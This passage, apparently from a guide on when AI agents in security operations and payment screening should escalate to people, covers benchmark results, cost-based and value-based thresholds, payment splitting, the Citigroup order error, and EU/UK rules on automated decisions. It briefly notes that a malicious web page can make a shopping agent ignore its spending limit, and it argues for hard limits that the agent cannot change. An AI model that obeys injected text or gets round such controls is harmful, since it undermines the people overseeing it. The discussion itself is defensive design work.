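Empty searches explain many of the missed attacks. The design that searched step by step closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. These closures were right 82% of the time, no better than closing alerts at random, since 82% of all alerts in the sample were harmless.

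Agreement between the designs was more informative than an empty search. All five closed the same 905 alerts, of which 26, or 2.9%, were attacks. Under the cost-based thresholds, the agent should close those alerts if a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, but send them to a person if it costs a hundred times as much. Escalating every alert that at least one design escalated would have sent 27% of alerts to people and still missed 11.6% of attacks.

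### How AIDA makes closing harder

In response, the researchers built AIDA, a system that cut missed attacks to 3.1%. One agent requests searches and proposes a decision, citing its evidence. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the reasoning, challenges the proposal. A judging agent then decides or asks for another round of searches. It can close an alert only if there is evidence of an innocent explanation or the search was thorough enough to justify closing, and it can escalate only with concrete evidence of malicious activity. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap in the evidence. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

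In one case, the first agent classified seven logins to an email account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The challenger pointed out that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the network, and the judge closed the alert. The judge overturned 31 proposals in total. All 31 were false alarms, so the reversals were correct but did not reduce missed attacks.

A smaller test on 300 alerts supports the same conclusion. The first agent working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, but raised five false alarms instead of one. It also used less than a fifth as much text. Much of the improvement in catching attacks may therefore come from the first agent's instructions, which say that when an attacker is scanning for weaknesses, the alert itself may be the only evidence, and that finding no related records does not make the alert harmless.

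That advice applies especially well to this sample because 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from reconnaissance, in which an attacker looks for ways in, and 220 of those were scans of a web server. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that weren't web server scans. The researchers had also adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. They then tested it on a second scenario with more varied attacks, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

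The result also depends on the model. With the same instructions and the 300-alert sample, Qwen3.5 9B caught as many attacks as GPT-4.1, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9%. A SOC that changes the model behind its agent needs to test the agent again. The rule on empty searches is easier to keep when the model changes, because ordinary code can stop the agent from closing an alert when every search came back empty, whatever p the agent reports.

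### SIR-Bench

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent that investigates security incidents in cloud accounts. They replayed variations of 129 real incident patterns to make 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. The paper's results by incident type imply a lower figure for the harmless cases, about 68.7%.

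AIDA's detection rate is almost the same, at 96.9%, and it dismissed 98.8% of harmless alerts. These results don't show that AIDA is the better system, because SIR-Bench's harmless cases were built to look suspicious, for example by having administrators do things that resemble an attack, while most of those in ALERT-BENCH were routine events such as successful email logins. The agents also searched different records and used different tools, and in each study the developers tested their own system.

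The share of attacks also differs, at 60% in SIR-Bench and 18% in ALERT-BENCH, and both are far above the rate in a working SOC. If one alert in 10,000 were an attack and error rates stayed the same, each agent would detect about 97 of the 100 attacks in a million alerts, but the Amazon agent would raise about 266,000 false alarms and AIDA about 12,000. Begimher and colleagues say human analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms, but those figures come from general SOC operations, and no analysts worked through the 794 cases.

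### Rare attacks and changing behaviour

Rare attacks make low probabilities hard to check. Suppose a SOC closes alerts when p is below 0.1%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of those alerts is an attack, it would have to examine a random sample of about 3,000 and find no attacks. Fraud is also rare in payment data. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) uses a dataset of 284,807 card payments with only 492 frauds. The part used to fit the calibration had 103 frauds, or about ten per group if they were spread evenly over ten groups.

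Calibration can also fail after a successful test because the cases change, which is called distribution shift. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect for a confidence score that averages a model's stated confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer. The calibration error was 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced the errors to 9.7 and 18.2, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large.

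Attackers cause such shifts deliberately. Suppose criminals learn that the bank's agent gives lower fraud scores to payments into accounts that have been open for years, and start buying old accounts to receive stolen money. The fraud rate among payments the agent scores at 1% could rise from 2% to 8%. The bank would still correct the agent's 1% to 2%, but releasing a €100 payment would cost €8 on average. The bank would find out only as customers reported the frauds.

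Frequent recalibration shortens that delay but cannot remove it. The separate check for unfamiliar cases can escalate anything that resembles few or none of the cases in the calibration data. This helps with new attack methods and with new systems whose normal activity the agent has never seen, but not against an attacker who imitates ordinary payments.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming that the agent's probabilities are accurate. Lin and colleagues describe it as producing a set of possible answers that is statistically guaranteed to contain the right one at least a chosen share of the time. For an alert, the set might contain "harmless", "attack" or both. The agent can close the alert when the set contains only "harmless" and escalate it otherwise.

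Suppose a SOC wants to miss at most 5% of attacks and has 99 past attacks that the agent did not train on. It scores them and takes the fifth-lowest score as its threshold. The agent closes a new alert only if its score is below that threshold. If the new alert is an attack like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five places, so the chance of missing the attack is at most 5%.

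The calculation has to use only attacks, because when attacks are rare, an agent that closes every alert is almost always right. The number of past attacks limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 99 past attacks, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1%, unless the agent never closes an alert. The guarantee is also an average over all attacks, so an agent could meet it by catching every web scan while missing most data thefts.

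The method assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. An adversary breaks this assumption by choosing the next attack after seeing which earlier ones got through. If attackers find a technique that scores below the threshold, they can keep using it, and the agent may miss all of those attacks while the calculated miss rate stays at 5%.

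## Setting limits by transaction value

The cost of releasing a fraudulent payment grows with the size of the payment. In the running example, a review costs €5 and stopping a genuine payment costs €20, whether the customer is sending €50 or €50,000. A larger payment therefore justifies a review at a lower probability of fraud.

### A threshold that falls as the amount rises

Releasing a payment of A euros costs pA euros on average. If the reviewer always decides correctly, a €5 review is cheaper than releasing the payment when pA exceeds 5, or p > 5/A. For a €100 payment, this gives the lower limit of 0.05 derived earlier.

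| Amount | Review once p exceeds | Or one fraud in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €10 | 50% | 2 |
| €100 | 5% | 20 |
| €500 | 1% | 100 |
| €1,800 | 0.28% | 360 |
| €5,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| €50,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| €400,000 | 0.00125% | 80,000 |

In other words, the agent should ask for a review when the expected loss is greater than the price of the review.

The upper end of the review range stays at 0.75 whatever the amount. The lower end, 5/A, reaches 0.75 at €6.67. Below that amount, a review always costs more than it saves, so the agent should decide by itself whether to release or block the payment. For example, it should block a €5 payment only when p is above 0.8.

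For large payments, the weakest assumption is that wrongly blocking one costs €20. A customer whose bank wrongly refuses a €400,000 transfer may lose the house she was buying. If that mistake costs €2,000, blocking is cheaper than a review only when p is above 0.9975. The agent should then release or block such a payment on its own only when it is almost certain.

### Why firms keep fixed limits

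Many firms use a simpler rule, such as "a person approves every payment above €5,000". Under that rule, the agent releases the €1,800 transfer without review, despite its expected loss of €108. The firm also pays €5 to review a €6,000 payment with a p of 0.01%, where the expected loss is 60 cents. A €5,000 limit matches the sliding threshold only when p is 0.1%. When p is 6%, the matching limit is €83.

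Some British payment firms have replaced simple value-based thresholds with checks that also depend on the type of scam and the customer's risk, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study for the UK's payments regulator.

A fixed limit still has practical advantages. A bank can explain it to staff in one sentence, and an auditor can check it against the payment records alone. Auditing the sliding rule also requires the agent's score at the time and the version of the model that produced it.

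The better argument for a fixed limit is that the agent's score may be wrong. At €400,000, the sliding rule relies on the agent to tell a fraud risk of one in 80,000 from a risk of one in 10,000. As the previous section explained, a bank needs about 3,000 audited cases with no fraud to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. To be as confident that the rate is below one in 80,000, it would need about 240,000 such cases, and few banks have close to that many large payments to audit.

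The bank can base the limit on the lowest fraud rate it can verify. If that rate is one in 1,000, the bank cannot show that the expected loss on an unreviewed payment above €5,000 is less than the €5 cost of a review. It should therefore send every flagged payment above €5,000 to a person and use the sliding threshold below that. If it audited 30,000 cases and found no fraud, it could raise the limit to about €50,000, provided the audited payments resemble the larger ones. With the €5,000 limit, criminals who find a way to get low scores can take at most €5,000 per payment without review.

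### Whose money is at stake

In the running example, the bank loses the whole amount when a fraudulent payment is released. In practice, the law divides the loss between the customer and the banks. The UK has detailed rules for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick a customer into sending them money.

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Groundbreaking new protections for victims of APP scams start today* (2024) sets out the main terms. The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities that make bank transfers between UK accounts. A firm must reimburse up to £85,000 per claim but may deduct an excess of up to £100, unless the customer is vulnerable. It can refuse customers who took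 part in the fraud or were grossly negligent, but it must prove the negligence. Customers have 13 months to claim.

The receiving firm pays half of the reimbursement. If a customer loses £1,800 and her bank deducts the full £100 excess, she gets £1,700 back and each bank pays £850. If her bank waives the excess, it pays £950, because it cannot recover any of the waived amount from the receiving firm (Freshfields, 2024).

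If a review costs £5 and the sending bank counts only its own losses, its threshold for the £1,800 payment, after deducting the excess, is 5/850, or 0.59%. That is about twice the 0.28% it would get by counting the whole amount. The bank loses at most £42,500 on a £200,000 payment, so its threshold is 0.012% instead of 0.0025%. The threshold stays at 0.012% for every larger payment, although the customer's loss keeps growing.

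A bank that charges the excess loses nothing on scams below £100, so it would not pay to review them. City AM's *UK launches world-first bank transfer fraud refund scheme* reported that such scams made up nearly a third of cases in the year before the rules began.

A policy therefore has to state whose losses count. If the sending and receiving banks each consider only their own half, both will review too little for the total harm. Using the whole amount avoids this and keeps the thresholds stable when regulators change the rules. PSR (2023) set the maximum reimbursement at £415,000, but PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams* (2024) proposed the lower figure a month before the rules took effect. For a bank that counted only its own losses, that change alone would have raised the threshold for the largest payments almost fivefold.

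The negligence exception is unlikely to save the bank much. According to PSR (2026), firms rejected only 3% of claims for customer negligence in the first 18 months. Recovering money helps somewhat more, since Frontier Economics found that sending firms got back 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

There is some evidence that liability changes what banks do. Frontier Economics estimated that the monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, with the largest falls at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. One firm with little previous exposure said the rules were the main reason it invested in new controls, including a way to hold risky payments and release them later. But the rules applied to all firms at once, so the study had no comparison group.

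Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports a more recent rise in APP losses, of 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026. The figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts scams when firms close the claims and includes payments outside the reimbursement rules. Frontier Economics counted scams when they happened, and its estimate of their value covers only those reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this approach misses many romance and investment scams, which victims often take much longer to recognise. The 21% fall is therefore reasonable evidence about scams that victims notice quickly, but little evidence about those they take longer to recognise.

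The rules may change again. PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027 on issues such as the care expected of customers and transfers between a customer's own accounts. In the United States, Pape's *GOP fraud plan* (2026) reports that Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee declined in July 2026 to make banks bear the losses from authorised scams. If the customer bears the whole loss, a bank that considers only its own finances has no reason to review the payment.

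### The EU rule that ties amounts to fraud rates

European law already sets a payment limit that depends on a firm's fraud rate. Electronic payments in the EU normally require strong customer authentication, in which the customer proves her identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a confirmation on her phone. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets a payment firm skip this for a remote payment if real-time analysis shows a low risk and the firm's overall fraud rate is low enough for a payment of that size.

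| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the share, by value, of remote payments of that type that were fraudulent over 90 days. Suppose a firm handles €2 billion of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €1 million are fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05%, so it can skip authentication for low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €1.5 million, the rate becomes 0.075%, and the firm must tell its regulator. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it must go back to authenticating payments between €100 and €250. It can use the exemption for those payments again after one quarter at or below 0.06%.

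The permitted fraud rate falls as the amount rises, much like the bank's sliding threshold. Multiplying each credit-transfer rate by its amount gives between 1.5 and 2.5 cents, so the expected loss stays roughly level. Above €500, this exemption is not available at any fraud rate.

The resemblance is only partial because the table uses a firm's average fraud rate, while p describes a single payment. The exemption also concerns a check the customer completes, which does little against APP fraud because the victim passes it herself.

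A bank could nonetheless apply the same idea to its own agent. For example, it could let the agent release payments of up to €5,000 while the audited fraud rate among released payments stays below a set level, and lower the limit after two quarters above that level. Victims of slow scams report them late, so the latest quarter's rate would be too low at first, and the bank would have to revise each quarter's rate as late claims came in.

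The EU is replacing its payment rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new legislation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The text becomes law only after the European Parliament approves it and the EU publishes it. The new regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor, so the amounts in the table should remain in force until at least the spring of 2028. They may change after that, because the Commission's original 2023 proposal left future exemptions to technical standards that the European Banking Authority would draft.

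Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2025) describes a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to loosen the fixed £100 limit on each contactless card payment. In December 2025, FF News reported that firms with strong fraud controls would be able to set their own limit.

### Splitting payments to stay below a limit

Anyone who knows a limit can stay under it by splitting a large payment. A criminal who wants €20,000 from an account with a €5,000 limit can send five payments of €4,000. The sliding threshold has the same weakness. If the agent gives each payment a 0.05% probability of fraud, the expected loss on each is €2 and the agent releases all five. But the payments are either all fraudulent or all genuine, so the expected loss on the series is €10, which justifies a review.

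Cash-reporting rules provide evidence that people split transactions to stay under a limit. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, and banks must add up a customer's cash transactions from the same day.

The 2015 federal indictment of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, describes how one person reacted to the limit. Hastert made 15 cash withdrawals of $50,000 each before bank staff asked about them in April 2012. From that July he withdrew less than $10,000 at a time, at least 106 times, for a total of $952,000 and an average of just under $9,000. He later pleaded guilty. The case shows how completely a limit on single transactions can fail once someone knows about it, but not how common splitting is, because the authorities see only the people they catch.

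People also split transactions for innocent reasons. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, describes a share order at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2018. An exchange rejected the order for exceeding its €20 million limit, so staff divided it in two, which satisfied the limit without making the client's position any smaller. Only the first part reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. The exchange had also rejected the matching sale for its size, but staff did not see that alert until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

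The usual remedy is a cumulative limit, which applies to a total instead of a single payment. The bank has to decide what to add up:

| Total | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All payments by one customer in a day | A thief emptying an account through many payees | Small payments spread over weeks |
| All payments from one customer to one payee over several months | A long-running scam | A thief who uses a new payee each time |
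| All payments from the bank's customers to one payee | An account collecting money from many victims | Criminals who rotate accounts |

Limits on the total sent to each payee are especially important for catching long-running scams. UK Finance reports that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what has happened. Suppose a victim sends €900 a week for ten weeks. These payments never reach a daily limit of €5,000, but a limit of €5,000 per payee over 90 days sends the sixth payment to a reviewer, because it would bring the total to €5,400. The reviewer can then stop the remaining €4,500, although the victim has already sent the first €4,500.

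The same limit would catch a tenant who pays €1,700 in rent each month if the 90 days include three payments. A reviewer can approve the landlord once and set a higher total for that payee. The bank should still keep some limit, because a criminal who takes over the tenant's account and also controls an approved payee's account could otherwise send that payee any amount.

### Spending limits for software agents that buy things

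Customers have begun to let software agents shop and pay for them. A €200 spending limit in such an agent's instructions gives weak protection, because the agent may misread it or a malicious web page may cause the agent to ignore it. Payment protocols for agents instead put the limit in a record that other parties can check.

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed statements of what the customer has authorised. The signature reveals any later change. If the customer is present at the purchase, she signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the customer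 was present.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. It attaches the limit to the means of payment. The merchant receives a token instead of card details, and the token works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. An agent cannot complete a payment above that amount, even if it has been persuaded to try.

Both designs suit a rule that ordinary code can enforce. A bank's system can refuse any payment outside the signed terms without needing a value of p from its screening agent. Payments within the terms still need screening, because a fraudulent shop can sell non-existent shoes for €190 to an agent with a €200 mandate, and a criminal can talk a customer into signing a mandate as well as into confirming a transfer.

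Splitting is a danger here too. If an agent can reuse a €200 authorisation, the customer could lose up to €200 on each purchase. The authorisation should either expire after one purchase or carry a running total. When several agents act for the same customer, the bank or card network has to keep the total, since no single merchant or agent sees all the payments.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

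On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order system created 349 stock orders worth $444 billion in total.

The trader did check the size of the basket, but looked at a field that depended on a missing price feed. The system had substituted a price of −1 for the real one, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

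The order system had two kinds of control. A hard block stopped an order, and no trader could override it. A soft block produced a warning that the trader could dismiss.

| What the system checked | Hard block | Soft block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of each stock order | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Number of shares in each stock order | 200 million | None listed |
| Each order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | None | 30% |
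| Value of the whole basket | None | $100 million |

At 08:56 the system displayed 711 messages in a single window, which showed 18 lines at a time. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were warnings. The warning about the whole basket gave no amount, because the system lacked the market data to calculate one. The trader could cancel everything or override the warnings, and overrode them without scrolling through the list.

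The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" to confirm the remaining 291 orders in a final window that showed their total value, about $196 billion.

Citigroup's trading software rejected another seven orders and began to sell the rest in small pieces. Its automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders while they were running. The desk covering for the absent monitoring team did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and cancelled the basket three minutes later. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European share indices had fallen sharply for a short time. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

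The hard blocks worked as designed, but they applied to each stock separately. The 291 orders that passed them averaged about $670 million, well below the $2 billion limit. The effect was the same as if someone had split a large order to get around the limit, though nobody had. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of the basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk got the same limit eleven days after the error.

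That limit is 69 times the value of the intended trade, so it would rarely interfere with ordinary business, yet it would have stopped the erroneous basket, which was 111 times the limit. A hard limit meant to catch gross errors can be generous, but it needs regular review. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock after a large price move. Citigroup raised the threshold for that control from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because markets were volatile, and did not reconsider it until after the error, when it returned the threshold to 5%.

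The warnings failed because they left the decision to the person who had made the mistake and still believed the order was for $58 million. A hard limit does not depend on that person noticing the mistake. But it also stops genuine transactions above the limit, so there must be a way to approve exceptions. Someone other than the person who entered the transaction should approve them, after checking the amount against an independent record.

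Instructing a payment-screening agent not to release payments above €5,000 works like a soft block, because the agent can still send the release command. The limit becomes hard when the payment system rejects that command unless a reviewer has approved the payment. The agent should not be able to change the limit, record the approval or split the payment, and the system should check cumulative totals as well as individual amounts.

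## Decisions the law reserves for a person

A bank sets its own confidence thresholds and value limits, and can change them when its costs change. Its legal duties to involve a person do not depend on those costs. Some rules require a person to take part before a decision takes effect, while others let the agent decide as long as the customer can have a person reconsider the result. The EU's AI Act mostly requires that people be able to supervise and override a system.

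| Rule | What it demands | Applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person decides, unless an exception applies | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A person reconsiders on request and, in some cases, decides | Since 5 February 2026 |
| EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76(5) | A person takes part in certain decisions about customers | From 10 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People can supervise a high-risk system and override it | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |

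The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both protect only individuals, so a company cannot rely on them when a bank blocks its payment.

Most decisions in a SOC, such as isolating a server or closing an alert, fall outside all four rules because they are about machines. But an agent that locks out an employee suspected of stealing data is making a decision about a person. A ten-minute lockout probably has too little effect to matter under the GDPR, but one that costs the employee a month's pay could matter.

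### Article 22 of the GDPR

The text reprinted in the DPO Centre's *Article 22* covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A legal effect changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, whether another effect is similarly significant depends on how strongly the decision affects the person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes them from something. The guidelines set no monetary threshold.

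Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. It applies whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to these decisions.

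### The SCHUFA ruling

That interpretation comes from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a loan applicant, named only as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

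The Court disagreed. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the dispute was over whether a score could be a "decision", and nobody contested that software produced the scores or that refusing credit is serious enough for Article 22. The Court relied on the German court's account that lenders refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. As National Law Review summarises the result, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

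The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the customer could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty under Article 22.

The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning extends to fraud scores. Suppose a vendor scores payments for several banks, and the banks refuse nearly every payment that scores above 0.75. Carrying out payments is part of implementing a customer's contract with her bank. If a refusal affects her significantly, the vendor's score may therefore itself count as the decision, and the vendor would need its own exception.

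The same could happen with a shared list of suspected fraudsters. If one bank's agent adds a customer to the list and other banks then refuse her an account almost automatically, the entry may already count as the decision.

### A blocked payment

If the payment-screening agent refuses the €1,800 transfer without a reviewer, software alone has made the decision, and the remaining question is how much the refusal affects the customer. She can probably pay another way if she was buying a bicycle, but if the money was a deposit and she loses the flat because of the refusal, the effect is closer to that of a refused loan. A refused €400,000 transfer that stops a house purchase is almost certainly significant.

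Refusing a larger payment is more likely to have a significant effect, but no amount is small enough to rule one out. Refusing a €60 payment can be serious for someone who needs to pay for heating. Holding the payment while a reviewer phones the customer usually does much less harm than refusing it, at least if the call comes quickly.

Article 22 has little bearing on releasing a payment, because a release carries out the customer's own instruction. Yet most of the bank's possible losses come from payments it releases. If Article 22 requires a person to decide whether to block a payment, the bank cannot defend an automated block by citing its cost-based threshold.

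A bank could argue that automated refusals are necessary for its contract with the customer. In their guidelines, the EU authorities interpret necessity narrowly but accept that high volume can make routine human involvement impractical. The argument is strong for screening all flagged payments but weaker for refusals alone. In the earlier calibration check, an agent with corrected probabilities would block only 50 of 10,000 payments without review, and a person could read those in five hours.

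The GDPR also makes an exception for decisions authorised by law, and its preamble names fraud prevention as a purpose for which the law may authorise them. EU payment rules require banks to monitor transactions for fraud, but that duty does not clearly authorise a bank to refuse payments without a person's involvement. A bank that relies on this exception should be able to identify the provision that permits the refusal and the safeguards that come with it.

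Consent is a poor basis for fraud control, because a customer must be free to withhold it.

For large payments, the simplest solution is to have a reviewer decide every refusal. This adds little work, because cost-based thresholds that account for the higher cost of wrongly stopping a large payment already send most of these cases to a person.

For small payments, the bank can let the agent refuse the payment and offer the customer a prompt reconsideration. Of the 50 blocked payments in the calibration check, eight were genuine. If only those eight customers objected, the extra work would take under an hour a day. Some customers deceived by fraudsters would object too, but there could be no more than 50 objections in total.

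### A closed account

Closing an account ends a contract, so it has a legal effect whatever the balance. Suppose the agent estimates a 99% probability that an account is collecting money stolen from other customers. That estimate may justify stopping outgoing payments at once, but Article 22 still requires a person to decide whether to close the account unless an exception applies.

The contract exception is harder to use here than for payments. A decision on a payment may have to be made within seconds, but a bank that has already stopped the outgoing money can usually wait a few hours for a reviewer. The customer also has more to lose, since she may be unable to receive her salary and other banks may turn her away.

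### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including a new version of Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

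The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling remain in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

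### The UK rules since February 2026

UK law now generally lets firms make automated decisions if they provide safeguards (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made this change by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. When an agent alone makes a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, the bank must inform the customer and let her comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention.

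A British bank can therefore let its agent close an account and have a person reconsider if the customer objects. Two restrictions can still require a person to be involved from the start.

Payments can reveal special category data, such as information about a customer's health, religion, ethnicity or trade union membership. If a decision relies even partly on such data, an agent can make it alone only if the customer has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest recognised in law and either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. To avoid this restriction, a bank has to keep such data out of the agent's decision. Deleting a "religion" field is not enough if the agent can still read that the customer pays a mosque every month.

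The other restriction, in Article 22B(4), bars a firm from making a significant decision by automated means alone if the data processing behind the decision relies, even in part, on recognised legitimate interests. Every use of personal data needs a legal ground, and the Act created this new one, which A&O Shearman's *Key data protection changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) lists among the main changes. A firm relying on it doesn't have to weigh its own interests against the customer's, and preventing crime is one of the recognised interests, so the ground is attractive for fraud screening.

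Suppose two British banks use the same agent, and it gives an account a p of 0.99. The first bank relies on ordinary legitimate interests, so it may close the account automatically and reconsider on request. The second relies on the new ground, so a person must take part before the account is closed. Whoever writes the escalation policy has to find out which ground the bank relies on and check again whenever the privacy team changes it.

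The safeguards also have to work in practice. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, may prioritise enforcement against automated systems that lack transparency or do not offer meaningful human intervention.

### Customer decisions under the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation goes further for some decisions. Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) reproduces the relevant text. Banks may use automated processes, including AI, but they need "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to:

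- start, refuse, continue or end a business relationship with a customer
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, which is one for somebody without an ongoing relationship with the bank
- increase or reduce the checks that the bank applies to a customer.

The customer can also obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity. The systems may process only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's rules on customer checks, so adding a reviewer does not make it lawful to give the agent other data.

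This list applies whether or not a decision is significant, and it has no exception for contracts or consent. It also covers decisions in the customer's favour, such as opening an account. If an agent opens 1,000 accounts a day and a person has to spend six minutes on each, the bank needs 15 reviewers. A bank that now opens accounts without staff may find this more disruptive than the rule on closures.

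A bank takes a risk if its staff only write the rules and check a sample of decisions. The regulation does not define meaningful human intervention, which leaves room to argue that this is enough, but the duty applies to "any decision" of the listed kinds, and the intervention must ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The bank also cannot meet the duty by waiting for complaints, because the customer's right to challenge a decision is a separate condition.

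The list does not include refusing a payment by an existing customer, so the €1,800 transfer still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. Nor does it include closing an internal money-laundering alert, unless closing the alert also decides whether the customer keeps her account or how closely the bank checks her.

A bank can enforce the duty with a hard block like the one described for payments, so that the account system rejects any closure a reviewer has not approved.

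### Supervision under the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

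Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. The payment-screening agent is therefore not high-risk on that ground. An agent that only defends computer networks is generally outside the list. Safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk, but according to the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components.

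These exceptions can stop applying if a bank uses an agent for another purpose. If the bank uses the fraud score to decide who gets an overdraft, the system is assessing creditworthiness. If a security agent also monitors and evaluates how employees behave at work, it may fall under the Annex III entry on employment. Even when an agent is outside the high-risk list, its use must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

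The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For private firms, the duties apply to systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore start using a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and avoid the duties until it significantly redesigns the agent. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, so the bank should check before switching models.

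### What financial regulators have published about agents

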